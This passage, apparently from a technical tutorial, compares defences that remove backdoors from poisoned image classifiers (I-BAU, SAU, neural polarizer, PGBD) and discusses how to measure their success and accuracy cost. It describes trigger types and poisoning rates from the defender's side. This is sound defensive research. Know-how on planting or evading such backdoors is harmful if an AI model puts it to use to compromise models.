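Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, drop both the search through the classes and the outlier test. Their method, I-BAU, looks for one change $\delta$ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, and trains the model to resist it:

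$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq C} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation raises the loss on the correct labels without targeting a particular class, so the number of target classes does not matter. The defence still relies on the trigger being one pattern, added to every image, with a length of at most $C$. Zeng and colleagues set $C = 10$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the running example's white square changes an image by at most about 5.2, so it fits within this limit.

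An obvious way to solve the problem is to find $\delta$, hold it fixed while updating the weights, and repeat. Over 20 runs this lowered the ASR slowly and erratically. Part of the trouble is that the most harmful $\delta$ changes whenever the weights change. Writing $H$ for the average loss, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}$$

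The simple procedure uses only the first term. This would be enough if the search always reached a point where $\partial H / \partial \delta = 0$, but in practice it stops earlier. I-BAU therefore estimates $d\delta/d\theta$ from second derivatives of the loss and includes the second term.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10 at a 20% poisoning rate, with 5,000 clean images. After the repair, the ASR was between 3% and 18%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Against an all-to-all attack, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 85% to 10%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 83%. When the model had seven triggers for seven different classes, the average ASR fell from 98% to 13%, but accuracy dropped by 8.5 points.

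I-BAU also worked with small clean sets. Against a watermark trigger, it left an ASR of 7.0% with 2,500 images, 5.2% with 500 and 4.0% with 100. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%, respectively. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.9%.

The paper also bounds how often a trigger within the limit can cause errors on new images. For a linear classifier with weights no longer than $C_\theta$ and images no longer than $\chi$, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \xi$:

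$$\Pr[\text{error on } x + \delta] \;\leq\; \hat{R}_\gamma + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi + C)}{\sqrt{N}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong, or right only by a margin below $\gamma$, when they carry $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.08 with 2,000 images and 0.37 with 100. The theorem therefore does not explain the good experimental result with 100 images, and the network in the experiments was also not linear.

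### SAU: from a permitted set to a bound

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), the method of Wei and colleagues, allows a different change for every image. The defender chooses a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes, for example all those that alter no pixel value by more than 0.2, and assumes that the trigger's effect on every clean image lies in it:

$$g(x, \Delta) - x \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_{cl}$$

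An adversarial example is an image that the model misclassifies after a permitted change. The adversarial risk $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ is the share of images in $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$ for which at least one permitted change causes an error. The trigger is a permitted change, so if it makes the model classify a cat as an airplane, the cat counts towards $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$. The same is true of every image on which the backdoor works, and therefore $\mathcal{R}_{bd} \leq \mathcal{R}_{adv}$.

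This bound is loose because small changes to an image cause even ordinary networks to make many errors unrelated to any backdoor. Wei and colleagues tighten it by comparing the model under repair with the original poisoned model, which the defender still has. A changed image that fools the model under repair belongs to one of three types, illustrated below with a picture of a cat.

| Type | Model under repair | Original poisoned model |
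|---|---|---|
| I (shared) | "airplane" | "airplane" |
| II | "airplane" | "cat" |
| III | "airplane" | "truck" |

Take a cat on which the trigger worked in the poisoned model, which answered "airplane". If the backdoor survives the repair, the new model also answers "airplane", so the triggered cat is a shared example. It cannot be of type II or III, because the poisoned model's answer is neither "cat" nor "truck". Let $\mathcal{D}_s$ be the images in $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$ on which the trigger worked originally. For these, the defender needs to count only shared examples:

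$$\mathcal{R}_{sub} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}|}\Big[\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_s} \max_{\epsilon \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(x+\epsilon) = h_{\theta_{bd}}(x+\epsilon) \neq y\big) + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}} \setminus \mathcal{D}_s} \max_{\epsilon \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(x+\epsilon) \neq y\big)\Big]$$

The second sum covers images on which the trigger never worked, so that the repair does not make them vulnerable. The result is $\mathcal{R}_{bd} \leq \mathcal{R}_{sub} \leq \mathcal{R}_{adv}$.

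Suppose there are 100 images that are not airplanes, and the trigger originally worked on 95 of them. After a repair, permitted changes fool the repaired model on 60 of the 100, including three of the five images on which the trigger had failed. On 18 of the 95, some permitted change makes the original and repaired models give the same wrong answer. The adversarial risk is 0.60, but $\mathcal{R}_{sub}$ is (18 + 3)/100 = 0.21, so the ASR on these images is at most 21%.

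The defender cannot compute $\mathcal{R}_{sub}$ because it depends on the trigger and the target class. SAU uses $\mathcal{R}_{share}$ instead, the share of the whole clean set for which a shared example exists. From the gaps that Wei and colleagues calculate, it follows that

$$\mathcal{R}_{bd}(h_\theta) \;\leq\; \frac{N}{|\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}|}\,\mathcal{R}_{share}(h_\theta) + \big(1 - \mathcal{R}_{bd}(h_{\theta_{bd}})\big)$$

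In the running example, 2,250 of the 2,500 images are not airplanes and the original ASR is about 95%, so the right-hand side is about $1.11\,\mathcal{R}_{share} + 0.05$. If $\mathcal{R}_{share}$ were 10%, the ASR could be at most 16%. But the company does not know the original ASR, and no practical search covers every change in $\mathcal{S}$, so a search that misses harmful changes will underestimate $\mathcal{R}_{share}$. The inequality is a good reason to train against shared examples, but it does not give the company a certificate.

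### How SAU trains the model

SAU alternates between two problems. In the inner one, the defender searches for a shared example near each clean image:

$$\epsilon_i^* = \arg\max_{\epsilon \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i+\epsilon), y_i\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(h_{\theta_{bd}}(x_i+\epsilon), y_i\big)\Big] - \lambda_4\, \text{JS}\big(p_\theta,\, p_{\theta_{bd}}\big)$$

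The part in brackets rewards changes that make both models misclassify the image. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two models' class probabilities differ on the changed image. Subtracting it rewards changes that bring those probabilities closer together. The search takes five gradient steps per image.

In the outer problem, the defender updates the weights. Let $\tilde{y}_i$ be the poisoned model's answer on the changed image:

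$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) - \lambda_2\, \mathbb{I}(\tilde{y}_i \neq y_i)\, \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i + \epsilon_i^*)\big)\Big]$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second lowers the probability of the poisoned model's wrong answer. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while 0.1 adds only 0.1.

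A model can satisfy this penalty without classifying triggered images correctly. If it changes its prediction for a cat image containing the trigger from "airplane" to "truck", it satisfies the penalty just as well as if it changes to "cat". On a VGG19 network with a BadNets backdoor, SAU reduced the ASR to 0.1%, but the model classified only 33% of the triggered images correctly.

Wei and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate with 5% clean data. The table gives the ASR (%) after each repair.

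| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 99.92 | 13.99 | 6.14 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 0.76 | 63.36 | 1.27 |
| LF | 99.28 | 1.41 | 21.83 | 4.18 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 98.27 | 1.28 | 1.67 |

I-BAU's weak result against Input-aware is consistent with its assumption of one shared pattern. But Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.02% for I-BAU against the same attack, so the assumption alone does not determine the outcome. SAU does not fail against any attack in the table, but it lowered accuracy by about two points against BadNets and 2.5 against Blended.

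### Testing the bound with numbers

Wei and colleagues assumed that the trigger changes each pixel value by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white square on a black corner changes values by 1.0, so that image breaks the assumption and the bound no longer covers the attack. The Blended attack meets the assumption because mixing in 20% of another picture cannot change any value by more than 0.2.

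In the experiments, however, SAU left a higher ASR for Blended, whose trigger is within the bound, than for BadNets, whose white square exceeds it. Training against small changes evidently also weakened the model's response to a bright patch, though this was not guaranteed.

SAU removed the WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, and Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. WaNet's warp changes pixel values by at most 0.172 on an average CIFAR-10 image and 0.348 on an average Tiny ImageNet image.

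### Why a larger permitted set costs accuracy

The company could raise the limit enough to permit the white square, but this would also permit changes that destroy the picture. With a limit of 0.5, a permitted change can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single answer, which is correct for only one of ten equally common classes, so the adversarial risk on the whole clean set is at least 90% for any classifier.

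Allowing a white square on a black background requires a limit of 1, which also allows a photograph of a cat to be changed into one of a truck. Both models would then answer "truck", which matches the changed picture but not the label "cat", so SAU would count the answer as a shared error and train the model not to recognise trucks. A real search of five steps may never find such a change, but the larger the set of permitted changes, the more often training discourages correct answers.

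Wei and colleagues varied what the model has to learn from the adversarial examples, but kept the limit fixed in their main experiments. On Tiny ImageNet with a Blended backdoor, SAU had 51.5% accuracy and a 0.02% attack success rate. When they used the same shared examples but forced the model to classify them correctly, accuracy fell to 38.4%. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores the poisoned model, had 46.4% accuracy and a 38% attack success rate.

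Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a large limit had no discernible effect on accuracy in I-BAU, probably because I-BAU applies the same change to every image. A single pattern cannot turn each cat into a different truck, so a larger limit is less likely to result in the model being trained to label an image "cat" when it now looks like a truck.

Changing the shape of $\mathcal{S}$ would suit the white square better than raising the limit. A set that allows any change to nine neighbouring pixels contains the square but keeps most of the image unchanged. It does not contain Blended, so the defender would need to combine several sets, which Wei and colleagues suggest as future work.

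### Filtering and separating features

Some methods act on the network's features instead of the input pixels. In the neural polarizer defence (NPD), Zhu and colleagues insert one extra layer into the poisoned model and train only that layer. The layer initially passes every feature through unchanged, then gradually learns to suppress those that a trigger would activate. The original weights do not change, so they still contain the backdoor and the defence depends on the added layer.

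NPD still trains its filter with a stand-in for the trigger. For each clean image, it picks the wrong class with the highest predicted probability and searches for a small pixel change that makes the model predict that class. Although the filter works on features, NPD makes the same assumption about the trigger's size as SAU.

The defence can fail if the defender guesses the wrong target class. In a test on one attack, training against changes aimed at the true target class steadily removed the backdoor. Training against changes aimed at a wrong class did not remove it, and with random classes the attack success rate rose and fell during training.

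The class-conditional version (CNPD) avoids the guess by using the poisoned model's first prediction to choose a filter. The defender trains a filter for every class. The unfiltered model classifies each image, then the system applies the filter for the predicted class and classifies the image again. If the image carries a working trigger, the first prediction is the target class, which selects the filter for that class. Each final prediction therefore takes two passes through the network. Two further variants share one filter between classes, which saves space when there are many classes.

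Zhu and colleagues prove that the corresponding risk is an upper bound on the backdoor risk if the trigger works on every image given to the poisoned model and changes no image by more than the chosen limit. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, the version with one filter per class reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 0.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. In the same comparison, SAU left 5.2% and I-BAU 26.8%. Against an all-to-all version of BadNets, CNPD left an ASR of 2.2%.

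In BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features, 2024), the defender finds the part of clean images' features that is enough to classify them and treats the rest as where a backdoor might act. A second network, the generator, then learns to alter images so that the useful part stays nearly the same while the rest changes as much as possible. The defender can fine-tune the model on these altered images with their correct labels. The generator can change each image differently, but the method assumes that clean and backdoor features are separable. That may not hold at low poisoning rates, where Min and colleagues found that the features of triggered images overlapped with those of real images of the target class.

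### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense: a direction instead of a trigger

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD), the method of Amula and colleagues, does not reconstruct a trigger and sets no limit on pixels. It assumes that a trigger moves an image's features in the direction of the target class. The defender computes a prototype $P_c$ for every class, which is roughly the average of its clean images' features, and draws the vector $V_c = P_t - P_c$ from each class to the target $t$. With $f(x)$ for an image's features, the added loss is

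$$L_s = \cos\big(\nabla L_p,\; V_c\big), \qquad L_p = \|f(x) - P_c\|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla L_p$ points from the prototype towards the image's features. Suppose there are only two features, with the cat prototype at (0, 0) and the airplane prototype at (10, 0). A cat image at (3, 4) has a gradient of (6, 8), so $L_s$ is 0.6. Training lowers $L_s$ by moving the image's features away from the airplane direction. If they move to (−3, 4), $L_s$ falls to −0.6. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus 10 times $L_s$.

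The basic version requires $t$, which Amula and colleagues obtain with Neural Cleanse. They consider its prediction of the class reliable even when the patch is wrong, but Neural Cleanse flagged no class in the Blended and SIG experiments described above. They recommend their slower version, which tries every class, when the defender has little confidence in the predicted class.

PGBD does not need the trigger to be a fixed pattern, so it can handle objects used as triggers. In a face recogniser where any pair of sunglasses was the trigger, PGBD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to 5%, whereas I-BAU only reduced it to 83%. But PGBD also lowered accuracy from 93% to 72%, and to 63% when the defender did not know the target class. When the triggers were face masks of different designs, a version of PGBD that relies on a reconstructed trigger left an ASR of 57%, compared with 3%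 for the basic version.

On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, with about 5% clean data, PGBD left an ASR of 0.8% for BadNets, 4.9% for Blended and 0.3% for SIG. Accuracy fell by 1.7, 7.0 and 5.7 points. It was least effective on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR stayed between 14% and 21% and accuracy dropped by 9 to 16 points.

### The choice in the running example

The company first runs the Neural Cleanse search on all ten classes, which took Zeng and colleagues about six and a half minutes on CIFAR-10. A white-square trigger should make "airplane" stand out, and the company can then retrain with the reconstructed patch. If no class stands out, the company cannot conclude that the model is clean, because the Blended attack would give the same result.

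The company then repairs further copies of the model with SAU and with the version of PGBD that needs no target class, and compares them with FST and D3 on the backdoors it has planted. Low poisoning rates matter most in this comparison. Wei and colleagues varied the rate for SAU only between 10% and 50%, while the company's threat model includes rates as low as 0.5%. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU at 0.5% against one trigger, and it left an ASR of 13%.

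The planted triggers should include a bright patch and a strong warp, since both can exceed SAU's limit of 0.2. If SAU removes them, the company has experimental evidence that SAU works on such triggers, but the company still cannot use the bound to rule out a backdoor with a bright patch.

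## Measuring whether the defence worked and what it cost

The company now has several repaired copies of its model and has to decide whether any is good enough to use. Unlike a researcher who planted the backdoor, it can't test them with the real trigger. It can measure how well each copy classifies ordinary images and how well the same repair removes backdoors that the company planted itself.

| Quantity | Researcher who planted the backdoor | Company |
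|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | yes, on 10,000 test images | yes, on a few hundred held-back images |
| Accuracy in each class | yes, on 1,000 images per class | roughly, on 25 images per class |
| Attack success rate (ASR) of the real trigger | yes | no |
| ASR of a trigger planted as a test | yes | yes |
| Accuracy lost by a clean twin | yes, after training one | no, because it lacks the training data |

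### What a low ASR should be compared with

Even a model without a backdoor has an ASR above zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) found that CIFAR-10 models trained with correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs as cats when the trigger was added, but only 0.1% of trucks as deer. An ASR of 5% after a repair would therefore be below the clean rate for dogs classified as cats, but 50 times the clean rate for trucks classified as deer.

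A researcher can find the right reference point by running the same triggered images through a matching clean model, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does. Measuring the ASR before the repair is just as important, because the attack may never have worked. When Xu and colleagues trained 11 models with the WaNet attack, three had an ASR of 37% to 75%, although their clean accuracy looked normal. A low ASR after repairing one of these would be weak evidence that the defence worked, so they counted only models whose ASR was at least 90% before the repair.

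### Recovered accuracy

Recovered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. When a triggered image comes from outside the target class, the model can assign it to the target class, its true class or another wrong class, so the ASR and the recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%.

Suppose a repair lowers the ASR in the running example to 5%, with a recovered accuracy of 60%. Of the 9,000 triggered test images that are not airplanes, the model classifies 450 as airplanes and 5,400 correctly. It assigns the remaining 3,150 to other wrong classes, such as "truck" for a cat. The attacker can no longer reliably choose the answer, but the model still misclassifies 40% of the images with the white square.

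A repaired model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still have low recovered accuracy, because it may replace the attacker's answer with another wrong one. For example, a model can satisfy SAU's penalty by giving any wrong answer other than the attacker's. The trigger may also distort or cover part of the picture, which would cause errors in a clean model too.

Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered images going to other wrong classes was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that more classes make it harder to recover the right one. Ordinary errors must explain part of the pattern, since their clean Tiny ImageNet model had only 58% accuracy. But the clean GTSRB model was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 one (98% against 94%), so ordinary errors can't explain why recovery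 was worse on GTSRB.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Benchmarks often combine the fall in ASR and the fall in clean accuracy into a single number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\, \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0,\, \text{fall in accuracy}) + 1\big]$$

If a repair lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90%, the rating is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,0.90 - 0.02 + 1\,] = 0.94$$

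A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is a complete failure. The formula also weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally. A repair that lowers the ASR from 95% to 0% and accuracy from 92% to 85% also scores 0.94, although many users would strongly prefer one of these two models.

The DER does not include recovered accuracy, so Wu and colleagues added a second rating, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in recovered accuracy. If recovered accuracy rises from 4% to 60% in the example above, this rating is ½(0.56 − 0.02 + 1) = 0.77. It is lower than the DER of 0.94 because some images now go to other wrong classes.

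Both ratings count a rise in clean accuracy as no change. Two repairs that each cut ASR from 95% to 5% have the same DER of 0.95, even if one keeps accuracy at 90% and the other raises it to 93%. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the DER, added this cut-off because they thought such rises were rare. But in their CIFAR-10 results, FT-SAM raised accuracy against four of ten attacks. The largest rise was for SIG, from 84.5% to 91.2%. Without the cut-off, this result would have scored 1.02, above the intended maximum of 1.

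A rise like this suggests that the poisoned model was unusually weak before the repair. The cut-off hides the rise, so readers of the rating see no drop in performance and no reason to look for an explanation.

### Measuring the cost on a clean twin

Accuracy can fall because a repair has removed a backdoor, or because the method damages any model it is used on. To tell these apart, Xu and colleagues trained each poisoned model together with a clean twin, using the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed but the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then ran the same defence on both. If $Q(\theta)$ is the clean accuracy of a model and $D(\theta)$ is the model after the defence, the two costs are

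$$c_{\text{poisoned}} = Q(\theta_{\text{poisoned}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{poisoned}})), \qquad c_{\text{twin}} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{twin}}))$$

They call the twin's cost the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

BackdoorBench's code does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins built with it usually had ten poisoned images among 50,000. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. Ten BadNets images had almost no effect, but ten Blended images gave an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model that had never seen the trigger. The Blended twins therefore had only one poisoned image.

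The table shows the average number of accuracy points lost in 11 pairs of CIFAR-10 models, with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. The averages include only pairs in which the defence brought the poisoned model's ASR to 5% or less.

| Defence | Lost by the poisoned model | Lost by the clean twin | 95% interval for the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
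| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.10 to 2.51 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 0.39 to 4.60 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 2.31 to 3.08 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 3.99 to 7.42 |

Every defence lowered the accuracy of the twins, the models that had no working backdoor. SAU and I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than the poisoned models', so their accuracy loss on poisoned models is not evidence that removing a backdoor requires a large loss of accuracy. ANP's loss on the twins would have been higher if Xu and colleagues had chosen its threshold without using the attack success rate, and Neural Cleanse's figure includes twins that it left unchanged because it detected no backdoor.

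A small loss can also mean that a method did very little. Blended twins lost only 0.20 points after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning almost never removed a Blended backdoor.

During fine-tuning, the poisoned models lost 0.88 points more than their twins. They started 2.06 points behind the twins and ended 2.94 points behind. The loss caused by removing the backdoor depends on how much of the original gap a successful repair should have closed, which nobody knows. Xu and colleagues therefore report both the 0.88-point difference and the final 2.94-point gap, and treat neither as the loss due to removal.

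The twin's loss matters to a company that isn't sure its model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}} + p\,c_{\text{poisoned}}$$

With $p = 0.1$, this comes to 0.5 points for NAD and 2.6 for SAU. Published comparisons usually report only the case $p = 1$, where SAU has the lower figure.

Building a clean twin requires the training data and knowledge of which images the attacker altered. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the twin with a clean model trained independently using the same recipe. On average this changed the estimate by 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, but by 1.58 points or more for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and ANP, whose results vary more between runs. One substitute model is therefore enough only for the first four methods.

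### A training schedule that made repairs look beneficial

Some papers report that a defence improved the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced part of this improvement to the settings BackdoorBench uses for three of its 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-aware). The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 passes through the data. BackdoorBench shortened training to 100 passes but kept the old schedule, which first lowers the learning rate after 100 passes, so the rate never falls.

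The resulting models are undertrained, and fine-tuning partly completes their training. To confirm this, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the accuracy of the clean twins and the average change after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Change after repair (points) |
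|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | constant (benchmark setting) | 91.50% | +1.84 |
| WaNet | lowered during training | 94.18% | −0.78 |
| BadNets | lowered during training (benchmark setting) | 93.71% | −0.50 |
| BadNets | constant | 91.09% | +2.08 |

In 131 of 132 runs, accuracy rose with the constant learning rate and fell with the lowered one, regardless of the attack recipe. None of these models had a working backdoor, so the gains did not come from removing one. Because the experiment changed only the schedule, it is much stronger evidence than a comparison between attacks would be.

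The results on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard fit this explanation. For CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poisoning rate, accuracy differed between attacks by up to 31 points before the defence, but by no more than 3.5 points after fine-tuning or NAD. The change in accuracy therefore depended largely on each model's accuracy before the defence.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on the undertrained models. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports that its repair raised average accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on clean twins of WaNet models, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the benchmark's schedule and fell by 2.59 with the corrected one. The other paper, on a method called CGD, reports a gain of 3.4 points against WaNet. CGD raised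 the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points with the benchmark's schedule and lowered it by 0.41 with the corrected one.

The DER makes this problem harder to notice. In a sample of leaderboard results, the cut-off replaced an accuracy gain with zero in 13 of 15 cases with the undertrained models, but in none of 25 with properly trained ones. Rankings of defences against the same attack are largely unaffected, because every defence starts from the same model. The problem matters when someone averages results over attacks or treats "no loss of accuracy" as a property of the defence.

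### Losses concentrated in a few classes

Overall accuracy can hold steady while one class becomes much worse. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compare the accuracy $A_c$ of each class $c$ before and after the repair:

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c(\text{before}) - A_c(\text{after})\big)$$

With ten equally common classes, a 20-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only two points, and with 100 classes by only 0.2 points. Gains in other classes can offset even these drops.

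In one experiment, D3 repaired a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-aware backdoor. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. The overall rise may partly reflect an undertrained starting model, since Input-aware is one of the three attacks with the faulty schedule, but the loss in the worst class would still be just as serious.

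Across other attacks, defences and networks, the classes with the largest losses varied and were not always the target class. Checking only one or two classes chosen in advance could therefore miss these losses, so the company in the running example should check all ten.

### Results beyond CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset in this literature, and a method that works well on it may fail elsewhere. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (whose trigger is a perturbation designed to cause errors) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned models. The almost 2,800 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing.

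On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor in place or ruined the model's accuracy. Clean models averaged about 69% accuracy before any defence. I-BAU reduced this to between 1% and 2% at every poisoning rate, including zero. NAD reduced it to 0.1%, which is the accuracy a model would get by giving the same answer for every image when there are 1,000 equally common classes.

ASR is not evidence about the backdoor when the model no longer works. I-BAU's average ASR on ImageNet-1K was below 5%, which would look like a success if it were the only number reported. NAD's was around 50%, probably because some of the ruined models assigned every image to the target class and others assigned none. Xu and colleagues avoid mistaking a ruined model for a cleaned one by counting a removal as successful only if accuracy stays within 20 points of its original value.

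Only Meta-Sift did well on ImageNet-1K, with an accuracy of about 71% and an average ASR of at most 1.4%. But it needs the training data, which the company doesn't have. It also did badly on the smaller CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 9% to 13% and the ASR rose to 68% at the highest poisoning rate.

Some defences also greatly reduced the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 models, which averaged about 80% before any repair. NAD lowered this to 68% and I-BAU to 40%. I-BAU's loss of about 40 points is far greater than the 5.7 points that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

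Using default settings on every dataset may have made some methods look worse than they are. NAD's published settings start with a learning rate of 0.1, which worked on CIFAR-10 but may be too high for a network trained on ImageNet-1K. A defender who tuned the learning rate might avoid the collapse. The experiments still show what happens when someone runs the downloaded code unchanged on a new task.

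Some of the attacks were also weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, WaNet had an ASR of only 34% to 48%, and on ImageNet-1K neither AdvDoor nor Narcissus exceeded 2%. An average ASR over several attacks is hard to interpret if some of them barely worked before the repair.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy changed little between runs for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A single successful run could therefore be luck. This is a particular problem for a real defender, who can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR.

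### Sampling error in the defender's measurements

A company with a few hundred test images also has to allow for chance. If a model classifies 93% of 500 held-out images correctly, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. A loss of one point is only five images, well within that margin. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,500 images, which is the company's entire clean set.

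Running both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both classify correctly, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the original model classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the repaired model does. Out of $n$ images, the estimated loss and its standard error are

$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

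Suppose $n = 500$, $b = 12$ and $c = 7$. The estimated loss is one point, with a margin of about 1.7 points. If the company had tested the two models on separate sets of 500 images, the margin would have been about 3.2 points.

Pairing helps most when the two models rarely disagree. But even here the company can't tell a one-point loss from no loss. At this rate of disagreement, it would need almost 1,500 images to get the margin down to one point. Its final check uses only 250, so the margin there is wider still.

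### Pass criteria for the running example

The company should write down what counts as a pass before it tests anything. If it sets the limits afterwards, it can choose ones that favour the copy it already prefers.

Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed if the ASR is at most 5%, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* limits the loss of clean accuracy to 5%. Neither limit has a justification beyond precedent, and a company whose classifier could make dangerous mistakes might need stricter ones.

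The company first rehearses each repair on copies of the supplier's model in which it has planted a backdoor. It uses three triggers (a bright patch, a faint picture and a strong warp), each at two poisoning rates with three random seeds per rate. This makes 18 rehearsals per method, which take three hours if planting and repairing each backdoor takes ten minutes.

To measure the results, the company adds the planted trigger to the 250 images it keeps for choosing settings. If the classes are equally common, 225 of these images are outside the target class. The company then picks one method, repairs the real model and checks it once on the final 250 images.

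| Measurement | Images | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of each planted backdoor before the repair | 225, with trigger | at least 90% |
| ASR of each planted backdoor after the repair | 225, with trigger | at most 5 images, in every rehearsal |
| Recovered accuracy after the repair | 225, with trigger | no more than 10 points below accuracy on the same images without the trigger |
| Loss of clean accuracy in the real model | final 250 | upper 95% limit below 5 points |
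| Loss in each class of the real model | final 250 | at most 5 of 25 images |

If a planted backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) does not reach 90%, the company has to plant it again with more poisoned images, because removing a weak backdoor proves little. After the repair, the trigger may still work on at most five images, or 2.2%, because a model with a true ASR of 5% would meet that limit only about 3% of the time. Before planting anything, the company should also test the supplier's original model on images with each trigger to measure the rate of ordinary errors. If that model already sends most triggered images to one class, the company may have found the real backdoor.

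For clean accuracy, the company adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated loss to get a one-sided upper limit. If the original model gets nine of the final 250 images right that the repaired model gets wrong, and the repaired model gets four right that the original gets wrong, the estimated loss is 2.0 points and the upper limit is 4.4, so the repair passes. If the first count is 11 instead of nine, the estimated loss is 2.8 points and the upper limit is 5.3, so the repair fails. With so few images, the company will sometimes reject a repair that is good enough.

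The check on single classes is much weaker. If a class had really lost 25 points, the company would see a loss of more than five images only about 60% of the time. A company that depends on one particular class should collect more images of it before the final check.

If the repair fails, the company can collect new images for another attempt or reject the supplier's model. It should not adjust the settings and retest on the same 250 images, since repeated attempts will eventually produce a pass by chance.

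## Testing whether the backdoor is gone or dormant

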